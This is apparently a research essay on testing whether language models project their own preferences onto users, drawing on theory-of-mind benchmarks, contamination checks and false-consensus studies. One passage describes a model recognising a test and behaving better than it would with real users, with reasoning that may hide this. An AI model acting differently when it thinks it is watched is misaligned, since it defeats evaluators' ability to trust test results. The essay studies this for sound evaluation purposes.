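The regression can also include the Bayesian standard. Let *E* be the logarithm of how strongly the evidence favours an option. A reasoner who followed Bayes' rule and gave each answer with the probability that it was right would have *a* and *c* equal to 1 and *b* and *d* equal to 0. If the reasoner chose the likelier answer more often than that, *a* and *c* would be larger but still equal. A value of *b* above zero means that the model's own taste affects its answers even after the regression controls for how common that taste is.

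Allouah and colleagues used a regression of this type in a shopping experiment. They showed agents eight products on a page and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over any given other product by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also favoured different columns, and telling them to ignore position made no significant difference. With more than two options, a tester should not assume that only the first place has an advantage, and the regression may need a separate term for each position.

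The shopping regression also had a term for each product, which captured what made the model choose it apart from price, position and the other variables. The prompt told the agent to buy what would suit a "typical person", so this term combines the model's own preference with what the model thinks most people like.

If the options are names or titles, the surface features that Blumer and colleagues examined, such as alphabetical order, also need to be balanced or added to the regression.

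Psychologists use a related method to study people. *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples’ smartphone communication* used a partner's actual mood and the judge's own mood to predict how the judge would rate the partner's mood. Both were predictors, but the judge's own mood was considerably stronger.

### Two models with opposite favourites

A regression can control only for influences the tester has thought of. Models may choose plain prose for some other reason, such as its resemblance to the text of the question. The tester can check for this by showing the same users to two models, one that favours plain prose and one that favours ornate prose.

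| Cause of the errors | Errors of model A, which favours plain prose | Errors of model B, which favours ornate prose |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Plain prose for users who like something else | Ornate prose for users who like something else |
| A shared pull towards plain prose, such as popularity | Plain prose for users who like something else | Plain prose for users who like something else |
| Guessing | Any style | Any style |

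The model in the example, A, made 36 errors towards plain prose and six towards jokes with 200 users who liked ornate prose, an excess of 15 points towards plain prose. Suppose model B makes 28 errors towards plain prose and six towards jokes with the same users. Its excess of 11 points can't be projection, because B favours ornate prose, and the same cause probably explains most of A's excess. If B instead made only six errors of each kind with these users but often gave ornate prose to users who like plain prose, projection would be the best explanation for both models' errors.

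Models with different favourites are easy to find. When Allouah and colleagues offered three models the same fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of them 45 per cent of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25 per cent of the time. An update can also change a model's preferences. The official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred different products from the preview version, and it favoured the top row where the preview had favoured the bottom one. Testers therefore have to measure preferences in the exact version they are testing.

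Two models also differ in many ways besides their favourites. Model A might be worse at reading feedback and more inclined to default to popular choices. The tester should therefore use several models with each preference, or give one model opposite preferences in separate trials. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports that a prompt such as "you adore cheese" changes which tasks a model chooses. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used written instructions to create agents with 23 different sets of priorities, covering, for example, how much to value their own gain, equality and the environment. It also included a control agent with no such instructions.

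Prompting is easy, but a prompted preference has the same weakness as the assigned taste for cookies in Ayaka's story. Training the preference into the model, as researchers have done with risk aversion, would be closer to how an assistant acquires its preferences.

No experiment has yet used the crossed design in full. Fish and colleagues came close by having 29 models with different attitudes to risk advise the same people, but they gave the models little evidence of what those people were like. Saponara and colleagues supplied such evidence in their main experiment. In their game, two players take turns either ending the game by taking three quarters of a growing pot or passing the decision to the other player. In the version that ends in an equal split if nobody takes the money, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4 took the money from the third turn onwards.

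Saponara and colleagues then showed the models how real people had divided points in an earlier task. In one set of prompts, the model had to predict what such a person would do in the game. The models generally passed more often when the earlier choices were more generous. On average, the gap between the models' answers and those of real players shrank by 36 per cent in this version of the game and by 25 per cent in one that ends with nothing for either player, though many models kept their characteristic way of playing.

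This is what one would expect if a model's own inclination affected its predictions about other people, but there are other explanations. A model might rely too heavily on the expectation that most people take the money early, and too little on what it has learned about this particular person. Three of the eight models also failed most attempts at a comprehension test about the game. A test for projection would have to check whether each model's errors about particular people lean towards the choices that model makes when it plays for itself.

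### A game in which the model has to act

Models lose nothing by answering a question about someone else wrongly. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) instead uses a game in which the model is a player and wrong moves lose points. This is the closest existing test to the one proposed here, but it concerns what the players know rather than what they want.

The model is player A, and it plays with teammate B against C and D. A text describes who puts which object into a bag, a box or a basket, and who enters or leaves the room. One player will have to say what is in a certain container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the model can ask another player what a container holds, tell another player what one holds, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing.

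Suppose B sees an orange go into the bag and leaves the room, and B will have to answer. If nobody touches the bag, the model should pass, because B already knows the answer. If someone swaps the orange for a banana, the model should tell B. The model can also be the one who leaves. If it has to answer and the others have stayed in the room with the bag, it should ask B, because the contents may have changed.

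Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models released since May 2024 by seven providers. Each model played each of 26 types of situation ten times, with different objects and containers. A player who always chose the same one of the two plausible moves would be right half the time.

Without reasoning first, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. Several newer models matched the human players at judging what others knew, but no model did much better than chance at recognising that it might be missing something itself. When models could reason before they moved, the best were almost perfect on all of the tasks, and some did as well as people at judging their own knowledge. Reasoning helped most by stopping models from sharing information when they shouldn't. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about an orange that B had seen, but passed when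 it could reason first.

Some errors about other players looked like projection. When Ackerman asked GPT-4o Mini what B believed was in a container whose contents had changed, it was right only 16 per cent of the time, and every wrong answer named what was really there. The model had attributed its own knowledge to B, just as a model that projects its preferences would attribute its own taste to the engineer. The better results on other players could be evidence against projection, since a reasoner has to know its own state to mistake it for someone else's, but they are averages over many situations and can hide such errors.

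Two control experiments help explain why the more capable models failed when they could not reason first. When a list set out what each player knew, these models' accuracy rose from 53 to 92 per cent for their own knowledge and from 64 to 97 per cent for telling true from false beliefs. They could therefore choose a sensible move once the facts were listed for them. The seven weakest models that were still available mostly did not benefit from the list, so they also had trouble choosing a move.

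In the other control, Ackerman kept the stories but asked the models questions with one-word answers instead of having them make a move. The capable models correctly identified a mistaken teammate's belief 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when they had to act. These figures are not quite comparable, because the question covered only mistaken teammates, while many of the wrong moves involved telling something to a teammate who was already right. The difference was much smaller on whether the teammate knew the contents, where the situations were the same. The models scored 95 per cent when answering and 89 per cent when acting.

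Ackerman also checked whether the models were keeping track of what the players knew. Among models that did not reason before answering, adding irrelevant events to a story made little consistent difference to performance, but adding changes in what the players knew lowered it. A test of desires could use the same check. If a model tracks a user's preferences, adding changes in what she likes should make the trials harder for it, while adding irrelevant remarks about the weather should not.

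Ackerman notes that it is an open question whether the difference between judging oneself and judging others extends to desires. One could adapt the game to test this by giving the model a point whenever a teammate receives the food they like, and deducting part of a point if the model asks first. Suppose the prior for crackers is 0.7. If the evidence favours the other food by 9 to 1, the model's best guess is that food, and it is right 79 per cent of the time. If the evidence favours the other food by only 2 to 1, the best guess is still crackers, and it is right 54 per cent of the time. If asking always reveals the teammate's preference and the deduction is 0.3 points, asking earns 0.7 points, so the model should guess when the evidence is 9 to 1 and ask when it is 2 to 1. With Ackerman's deduction of half a point, the model should never ask about a choice between two foods, because its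 best guess is right at least half the time.

Letting the model ask what the user wants would show whether it guesses when it should check, which a forced choice can't show. For example, a model that hands over crackers after an ambiguous smile has made the best guess, but it should have asked. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* suggests that this fault may be common among frontier models.

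### Asking, recommending or acting

The tester can use the same users and descriptions in three formats.

| Format | What the user or tester asks | What else can cause a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of these would she like best? | Missing or misreading her reactions |
| Recommendation | Which of these should I use? | A belief that another style would suit her readers better |
| Action | Please write the description. | Writing habits, or an inability to write in her style |

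Questions about what the user wants are the easiest to score and give the clearest measure of the model's understanding. They may also overstate how well the model performs in actual use, because their wording indicates that the answer depends on the user.

Recommendations are closer to what people ask of assistants, and models' advice about donations closely followed their own preferences when users gave no sign of theirs. But good advice doesn't always match a person's taste. If the engineer's relatives have complained about long-winded newsletters, plain prose may be the better recommendation. The tester should leave such details out of the story, or say that the description is for the engineer's own enjoyment.

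Actions matter most to users but are the hardest to interpret. If the model writes freely, there is no fixed third option, so people or another model must sort the results by style (plain, ornate, jokey and so on) without knowing whom each was for. The model's own preferences may also differ in this format. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that agents prefer information from some sources over others, and that these preferences vary with the situation and can completely override the content. Simple instructions were often not enough to prevent this. The tester should therefore measure the model's preference again in each format.

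Using all three formats with the same users helps to locate a failure. If the model correctly names the engineer's taste and recommends the ornate description but writes a plain one, it has identified what she likes. The tester can then ask directly for ornate prose. If the model still writes plainly, it probably can't write in that style. If it writes ornate prose well, it had the ability but did not use her preference when writing for her.

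## Keeping memorised tasks out of the result

A language model may pass the broccoli task because its training data included descriptions of the experiment. Psychologists have retold it in textbooks, papers and talks since 1997, usually with the outcome. Chandra and colleagues state in one sentence which food the adult liked, which one the children liked and which one the children gave her. A model trained on enough such sentences could answer "broccoli" without using anything in the story in the prompt.

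Contamination is the presence of a test, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. The model may have memorised the wording, especially the link between the adult and broccoli. It may also have learned the template, in which someone smiles at one food, grimaces at another and asks for more, or the rule that other people want what you don't. Changing the names and foods guards against memory of the wording, but the model can still use the template or the rule to reach the right answer.

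### What models know of the famous tests

As a check before writing *ToMBench*, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of the Sally-Anne test. In this test, the best-known false-belief task, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out. Both models reproduced the names, the objects and the answer.

This was a single example, and it did not involve desires. It also proves only that the models knew the test. A psychology student could also recite the test and still reason properly about a new story.

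Chen and colleagues wrote every story in the benchmark from scratch, so the models could not have seen the wording. Even so, one version of GPT-4 beat the graduate students on the false-belief task, although it trailed them by about ten percentage points across all eight tasks. The researchers attribute this to published false-belief stories being plentiful and following a strict template. If they are right, new wording alone does not remove the advantage of having seen similar stories.

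### Small changes to a familiar story

The psychologist Michal Kosinski also tried to rule out memorisation. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief stories for him by hand. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took stories from an early version of Kosinski's study and altered details that should change the answer. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag.

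| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, Mark takes a cat out of a basket and puts it in a box while John is away. When asked where Mark, rather than John, thought the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99 per cent.

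Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the answers rather than learned to multiply.

The argument works only if the failure has no other cause. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that GPT-3.5 also gave the wrong answer about what Sam loves eating when the bag was transparent. An extra space in the prompt, which raised the probability of "chocolate" from 36 to 53 per cent, probably caused that error. A tester should therefore try several harmless rewordings before drawing conclusions from a single failure.

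In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) looked for a different explanation of the failures with transparent containers. In their example, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. The question is about a desire, but the answer depends on what she believes. Across 14 such stories, GPT-4 was right about 20 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

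The researchers then spelled out one step of the reasoning at a time. Saying that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container after reading the label raised GPT-4's accuracy to 40 per cent, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90. Accuracy was only 27 per cent when they added instead that she recognised what the label said, so the extra length did not explain the improvement.

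Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what it holds. Without that inference, the label is Anna's only clue and "jam" is a sensible answer. Even a score far below chance therefore doesn't prove that a model is reciting a memorised answer. But the familiar story may have kept GPT-4 from making the inference. One could test this by leaving out the label and asking whether Anna knows what is in the container. If the model answers yes, but still answers "jam" when the label is there, memory becomes the better explanation.

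### Do newer models still fail?

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) report that reasoning models mostly don't fail when the stories are altered. Ullman's stories were public by then, so they wrote two new ones for each of seven alterations. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all reasoning models, and gave full marks only for a correct answer with a correct explanation. The models earned between 85 and 100 per cent of the marks on five of the alterations. Claude earned 100 per cent with reasoning and 70 per cent without.

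One of the other two alterations makes the containers transparent in a story like the one about the cat. Only GPT-5 scored any marks on it, and it got half of those available. The other alteration places the object on top of the containers instead of inside them, and every model scored zero.

In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude noted that Adu had not seen the move, called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. The expected answer is the suitcase, because Adu would see the flower there when he came in.

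This looks like a memorised answer to a changed question, but de Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the room. Both explanations fit the result, so a tester could try to separate them by adding that Adu sees the flower on the suitcase as he walks in. A model that failed only because it couldn't picture the room should now answer correctly, while one that follows the memorised template may still answer "chest". People should also take the altered test, because adults sometimes fail altered versions too.

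This experiment tested models from 2025 and used only two stories per alteration. Some older models have scored much lower. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a study by Sclar and colleagues that varied who enters, leaves, speaks and moves things. GPT-4o scored 9 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored zero, but the stories were selected to be difficult for models, so these scores don't show how often the two would fail on ordinary stories.

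Sahin and colleagues tested whether two open models relied on memorised stories to succeed by studying their attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of heads responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world. Mostly the same heads responded when a photograph was out of date, and when a Python program had copied a list before changing the original. Across all heads, the pattern of effects was very similar for beliefs and code, with a correlation of 0.87.

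The researchers also added the signal that marks an outdated photograph to prompts about beliefs, and it shifted the model's answers at least as strongly as the signal from the belief stories. A memorised story about Sally could not explain this, so these models have a more general way of detecting outdated records. The experiment used only three story templates, so the models may still fail to use this ability when a story departs from the usual layout. The result is also weak evidence about desires, because another person's preference, such as a taste for broccoli, is not an outdated record.

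### When familiarity lowers the score

Contamination can make a model look worse than it is, although the usual concern is inflated scores. Suppose a model recalls the famous answer on a share *r* of trials and otherwise reasons correctly with probability *s*. It scores *r* + (1 − *r*)*s* on the original story and (1 − *r*)*s* on an altered story where the famous answer is wrong.

If *r* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.9, the model scores 93 per cent on the original and 63 per cent on the altered version. Relying on memory raises the first score by three points and lowers the second by 27. The model would score 78 per cent on a test with equal numbers of both, although it reasons correctly 90 per cent of the time when it doesn't rely on memory.

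An alteration can also make a story harder to follow, so the gap between the two scores may overstate *r*. The tester can correct for this by making the same alteration to a story about invented foods, which has no famous answer. If the model scores 90 per cent on that altered story and 63 per cent on the altered broccoli story, then 1 − *r* is 63/90, or 0.7, and *r* is 0.3. This measures only memory of the wording, because a story about invented foods may still follow the familiar template.

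A model that answers wrongly from memory may still be able to work out the right answer. De Haan and colleagues switched off Claude's reasoning and told it about Jake, who fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes". Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When they asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there himself.

### One desire story with six changes

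The same approach would work for desires, though apparently nobody has run a full set of alterations. The table starts from a story in which the adult smiles at broccoli and grimaces at crackers, while "you" prefer crackers. A model that has memorised the wording answers "broccoli". One that has memorised the template chooses the food she smiled at first, and one that has memorised the moral chooses the food "you" don't like.

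| Story | Wording | Template | Moral | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Broccoli | Broccoli | Broccoli | Broccoli |
| She likes the crackers and dislikes the broccoli | Broccoli | Crackers | Broccoli | Crackers |
| The foods are "dremmels" and "tovas", and both she and "you" like dremmels | A guess | Dremmels | Tovas | Dremmels |
| She likes both foods equally | Broccoli | Either | Broccoli | Either, or a question to her |
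| She enjoys the broccoli, then goes off it and takes to the crackers | Broccoli | Broccoli | Broccoli | Crackers |
| She tastes both foods with her back turned | Broccoli | A guess | Broccoli | "I can't tell", or crackers if forced to choose |
| She shows no feelings but keeps picking crackers from a bowl of mostly broccoli | Broccoli | A guess | Broccoli | Crackers |

When the adult has her back turned, the text must not mention her reactions, because the model could read them there. Without that information, the model isn't wrong to choose crackers, since most people probably prefer them. The story about the bowl borrows from Ma and Xu's experiment with two-year-olds, and it works only if broccoli is easier to get than crackers.

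In the changed stories, the correct answer is often "crackers", so a model that projects a liking for crackers onto the adult will also do well. The tester therefore needs a second set with the two foods swapped in the adult's reactions and choices. A model that relies on the wording will answer "broccoli" in both sets, a model that projects will answer "crackers" in both, and a model that follows the evidence will change its answer between sets.

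If a model fails one of these stories, the tester can add the missing steps one by one, as Pi and colleagues did. In the story about the adult who changes her mind, the tester might first add that she no longer enjoys broccoli, then that she would now rather have crackers. If the model still gives her broccoli after both additions, a missed inference is very unlikely to explain the failure.

Trials about writing styles carry less risk of memorisation, because no famous experiment involves, for example, a retired engineer who wants ornate prose. A model could still apply the general lesson that other people's preferences differ from its own. The test therefore needs trials in which the person shares the model's preference, to detect a model that just avoids its own favourite.

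### Questions written by a model that takes the test

Writing enough new stories by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use a model to write them. GPT-5.1, for example, helped write 44 of the 46 tasks in *CogToM* and was then tested on the benchmark. Tong and colleagues revised or dropped questions when annotators disagreed with its answers or found a fault.

This is sensible quality control, but it can favour the model that wrote the questions. Suppose GPT-5.1 and a rival would each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and the researchers drop five that GPT-5.1 would get wrong and the rival would get right. GPT-5.1 then scores 90 out of 95 (95 per cent), while the rival scores 85 out of 95 (89 per cent). Dropping the five questions was right if they were faulty, but nobody checked for faults that only the rival would have detected.

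The advantage can't have put GPT-5.1 far ahead, since Qwen3-235B did about as well or better overall. GPT-5.1 could not have had this advantage on the yummy-yucky task, because the annotators accepted every answer. A different concern is that GPT-5.1 wrote that task's stories from the researchers' examples, so they are likely to share a template, and in the published example the right answer is still broccoli. Not every model benefited from this, since Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5 per cent on the task.

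In a fairer design, two models would each write half of the questions and then take the whole test. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| | Questions by model A | Questions by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 84% |
| Model B | 80% | 82% |

Model A scores 8 points higher on its own questions than on model B's. Model B scores 2 points lower on A's questions than on its own, so A's questions are not simply easier. The two models gain a total of 10 points from answering their own questions, or an average of 5 each. The tester could leave out each model's own questions when comparing it with others.

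### Private and freshly generated questions

The most direct protection is to keep the questions private. This keeps them out of public training data, but a company that runs its model on its own computers still receives every question the tester sends. Other researchers can't check a private test for faults such as the ambiguous weekend outing in *ToMBench*. Secrecy also doesn't help if the hidden stories follow a template the model has seen many times.

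Generating new questions for each test avoids some of these problems, as long as the generator changes more than the nouns. GPT-5.1 could not write usable new questions for one of *CogToM*'s spatial tasks, so the researchers used a script to replace the objects in five examples. That produced 300 questions with only five underlying structures, so a model that had learned those structures could answer every question.

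A better generator would vary what happens, such as whether the adult changes her mind and whether "you" can see her face, and work out the right answer from these events. But Ullman warns that once such a generator is public, developers can train a model on its output until it passes, and passing wouldn't show what the model has learned. He admits in a footnote that his own paper has the same problem. A tester could therefore publish some kinds of alteration and hold back others. If a model does well on the published kinds but poorly on the hidden ones, and people find both equally easy, the model has probably just learned to pass the published test.

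### Recognising a test

A model can also recognise that it is taking a test, even if it has never seen the question. De Haan and colleagues found that the models' reasoning sometimes identified a story as a classic false-belief test. The researchers doubt that this explains the models' success, because the models also did well on other kinds of task.

A test of projection can give the wrong result if the model behaves better than it would with a real user. When a user praises one style, rejects two others and then offers three matched descriptions, the model may detect that it is being tested on her taste. It might then set its own favourite aside during the test, but write plain prose for the next engineer who asks for help with a newsletter. New questions don't solve this problem, because the model can recognise the purpose of the test even when the wording is new.

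A model's written reasoning can show that it has recognised a test, but the absence of any mention doesn't rule this out. De Haan and colleagues found that the published summaries of GPT-5's reasoning often left out most of it, and a model may also recognise a test without writing that down.

A more informative experiment would place the engineer's reactions in a long, ordinary conversation about her newsletter and then ask the model to write the hotel description. In half of the trials, the prompt would begin by announcing a test of how well the model understands other people's preferences. If the model wrote plain prose less often after the announcement, ordinary test scores might understate how much it projects. If the announcement made no difference, the model may behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test without being told.

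## What models assume about people they know nothing about

Some trials in the proposed test give the model no information about the user, so the answer can only reflect what the model assumes about strangers. If it picks plain prose for a stranger, it may be projecting its own preference, or it may have learned that most people like plain prose. Psychologists have had the same difficulty distinguishing these explanations in human subjects since the 1970s.

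### People who would sign and people who would not

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a man outside a supermarket says he has filmed the reader praising the shop and asks to use the film in a commercial. The students estimated how many of their peers would sign the release, then said what they would do themselves. On average, those who would sign estimated 75.6 per cent, and those who would refuse estimated 57.3 per cent.

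Both groups thought that most people would sign, so people can show the false consensus effect without believing they are in the majority. The effect requires only that people who choose an option think it is more common than others do. Across the four stories, the two groups' estimates differed by an average of 17.2 points.

The researchers asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Those who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of students would do so, while those who refused estimated 33 per cent. The gap was about the same when other students only imagined the request, with estimates of 61 and 30 per cent. The effect also appeared for some ordinary tastes. Students who preferred brown bread to white estimated that 52.5 per cent of students shared this preference, while those who preferred white estimated that 37.4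 per cent preferred brown.

Ross and colleagues suggest several causes. For example, people mix with others like themselves, so they see a biased sample. Readers also fill in the gaps in a story, and someone who imagines the man with the camera as charming is more likely both to sign and to expect others to sign. A vague story could likewise link a language model's choice to its estimate of what others would choose, without any projection, so test items should leave little to imagine.

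### Dawes's defence

When the two groups give different estimates, at least one must be wrong. But the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that neither is necessarily reasoning badly, because each person's own choice is evidence that the others lack.

*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains the argument with an urn of red and blue chips in which every mixture is equally likely. After someone draws *n* chips and finds *k* blue ones, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A person who draws one blue chip should therefore estimate that 67 per cent of the chips are blue, and a person who draws one red chip should estimate 33 per cent. If one's own choice is like a single chip, a gap of 33 points is justified, and the students' gap of 17 points looks too small.

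That figure applies only to someone who knows nothing about other people. If a person's knowledge is worth as much as *N* observed cases, with complete ignorance counting as two, their own choice should shift the estimate by 1/(*N* + 1). With 20 cases the justified shift is about five percentage points, and with 1,000 it is a tenth of a point.

Some gaps between the guesses of people who made different choices are too large for even ignorance about others to explain. The research blog Data Colada reports that people who had bought laundry detergent thought 69 per cent of others had too, while those who had not guessed 29 per cent. The true figure was 42 per cent. The two guesses are 40 points apart, even though shoppers surely know something about how often people buy detergent.

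Projection can therefore be sound reasoning or a mistake. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) define it to include both, and call it rational when one's own type is informative about the other person's.

### The part that remains an error

Krueger and Clement devised a measure of the mistaken part of people's tendency to assume that others share their preferences. Suppose that 70 per cent of filmgoers like actor A, 70 per cent like B, 30 per cent like C and 30 per cent like D. Someone who likes A, B and C cannot tell that C is unpopular, so the best strategy is to assume that all three are popular, but this leaves open how popular to assume they are.

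If this person estimates 80 per cent for each of the three actors they like and 20 per cent for D, the errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10 points. The person overestimates only the actors they like, and the correlation between liking and error is 0.66. If the estimates are 60 and 40 per cent instead, the errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10, and the correlation is −0.17. Krueger and Clement call a positive correlation the truly false consensus effect, because it shows that the person projected more than the evidence justifies.

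Researchers asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements, such as "I like poetry", and how many people in general would agree. The students tended to project their own answers onto others. On average, the correlation between a student's answers and the errors in their estimates was 0.16. Neither warning the students about this bias nor showing them the true figure after each estimate reduced it. But projection also made their estimates slightly more accurate. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true figures, and this vanished when the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers.

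In another experiment, Krueger and Clement told students about the sandwich boards and asked how many people had agreed to wear one. Students who would have agreed themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused. The researchers then told them that 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed. The gap should have shrunk to less than five points, but it was still 15.

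Other experiments found no such error. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, Engelmann and Strobel (2000) paid people for accurate guesses. According to *Opinions on the Tax Deductibility of Mortgages*, each of 16 people chose between two options, learned what four others had chosen and predicted the choices of the remaining 11. They gave their own choice no more weight than anyone else's. But the effect returned in a later experiment, reported in *The False Consensus Effect* (2004), when people had to make a small effort to get the information. Engelmann and Strobel attribute this to a failure to process available information, not to egocentrism. A model could fail in a similar way if it learned what people prefer during training but used that knowledge only when it reasoned before answering.

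### The same stories, given to four models

*People will agree what I think* reported a false consensus effect in language models. In 2024, the researchers gave Ross's four stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and had each model play 40 students with different names, half of them Korean and half American.

The models' choices hardly varied, with all 40 characters choosing the same option in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story. The test needs people who chose each option, so the researchers wrote a choice into the conversation as if the model had made it, then asked the model what percentage of its peers would choose each option. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model's estimate for an option was when the researchers had planted that option rather than the other.

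| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Students in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a paper alone or in a group | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Sign the supermarket's release or refuse | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Pay a speeding fine or contest it | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Vote for or against space funding | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

(The 2024 paper gives the students' last figure as 17.2, but that is their average over all four stories.)

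Twelve of the 16 gaps between planted choices were statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it would be with independent participants, because all 40 "participants" were one model under different names, set to give its most likely answer each time.

A bigger problem is that the planted choice was not the model's own. The gaps show that a sentence in the conversation can shift an estimate, but this may only reflect a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text. The paper's second study supports this reading, because the gaps changed in ways that a stable preference for signing or refusing can't explain. When the researchers added an argument for the option that the model had supposedly rejected, the gap in the supermarket story reversed for all four models, with Mixtral's going from 40.5 to −33 points. Adding a paragraph about unicorns at an ice cream party raised Llama 2's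 gap from 1 point to 37.

Reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-4's gap on space funding fell from 20 points to 0.3 when it reasoned first, but its gap in the supermarket story rose from 8.3 to 24.5 when it reasoned and then reconsidered.

The researchers also checked the four combinations in which a model's free choices had varied. GPT-4 and Llama 2 showed gaps of about 20 points on space funding. The other two gaps, 0.3 and 1 point, were not significant. Even the large gaps are hard to interpret because a character's name and nationality could have influenced both the choice and the estimate.

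When free to choose in the speeding-fine story, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral contested the charge for every character. Yet even after a planted decision to contest, they estimated that 60, 70 and 57 per cent of their peers, respectively, would pay. They expected most people to do the opposite of what they had chosen, so they were not simply assuming that others would choose as they did. In the supermarket story, the models' estimates may have leaned towards their own choices. The two models that always signed estimated on average that about 63 per cent of people would sign, while the two that always refused estimated about 52 per cent. With only two models on each side, this difference could easily be chance.

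A cleaner test would drop the characters and the planted answers. The tester would ask a model for its own choice in one session and for an estimate of other people's choices in another, then repeat this with models that choose differently. The test would also have to use current models, since companies have replaced these four several times.

### Models that agree when people do not

Models that choose differently are harder to find than one might expect. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for advice on 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies or let it go. Ten people marked the better course in each dilemma. The models were told to recommend one course and answered 20 times in their own words. Another model then sorted the answers.

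When people were evenly divided, a model gave its more common recommendation more than 91 per cent of the time on average. Ten models from different families, giving one answer each, agreed at least 83 per cent of the time. Chance would produce much less agreement. If ten people each toss a coin, on average 62 per cent of them get the more common side.

A model can reasonably give the same advice every time, since an adviser who thinks one course slightly better will always recommend it. Agreement between models is more surprising because, as Taubenfeld and colleagues note, nothing requires different models to agree.

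This agreement makes it hard to test two models with opposite favourites on the same users. When ten people split five to five, 25 of the 45 possible pairs (56 per cent) disagree. When an average of 83 per cent of ten models choose the same option, at most about 31 per cent of pairs disagree. A tester using a typical pair of models would therefore have to discard about two thirds of the dilemmas, even among those that divide people evenly.

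A favourite that nearly every model shares cannot be told apart from a popular default, so the tester needs items on which the model's favourite differs from most people's. The table uses a choice between booking a trip immediately and waiting.

| What most people prefer | What the model prefers | Projection predicts for a stranger | The popular default predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting |
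| Waiting | Booking | Booking | Waiting |
| Neither, as people are evenly split | Booking | Booking | No consistent answer |

Some cases in Taubenfeld and colleagues' data may belong in the second row. Even when at least eight of the ten people agreed, some frontier models recommended the opposite in 15 to 20 per cent of cases. One user had five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and had not yet checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

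Grok was giving advice, so the tester would first need to check whether it would also book if the choice were its own. The tester should then ask, in a separate session, how many people in 100 would book, because a model that knows nothing about a person can only rely on what it believes to be popular. If Grok estimated 20 but still expected a stranger to book, it would be projecting. If it estimated 80, its own preference might have distorted the estimate, or it might be wrong about people for some other reason. Comparing its estimate with those of models that would wait could help distinguish these two explanations.

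### A crowd, or one person at a time

A short profile of the stranger may change little. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had GPT-4.1 simulate the participants in 29 studies, in which a total of 2,073 people had chosen between visual designs. The model identified the most popular design in 53 per cent of the 78 tasks. The newer GPT-5.2 did so in 65 per cent, but the researchers found no significant improvement. All three are affiliated with UXtweak, which hosted the studies on its platform and offers such tests with real people.

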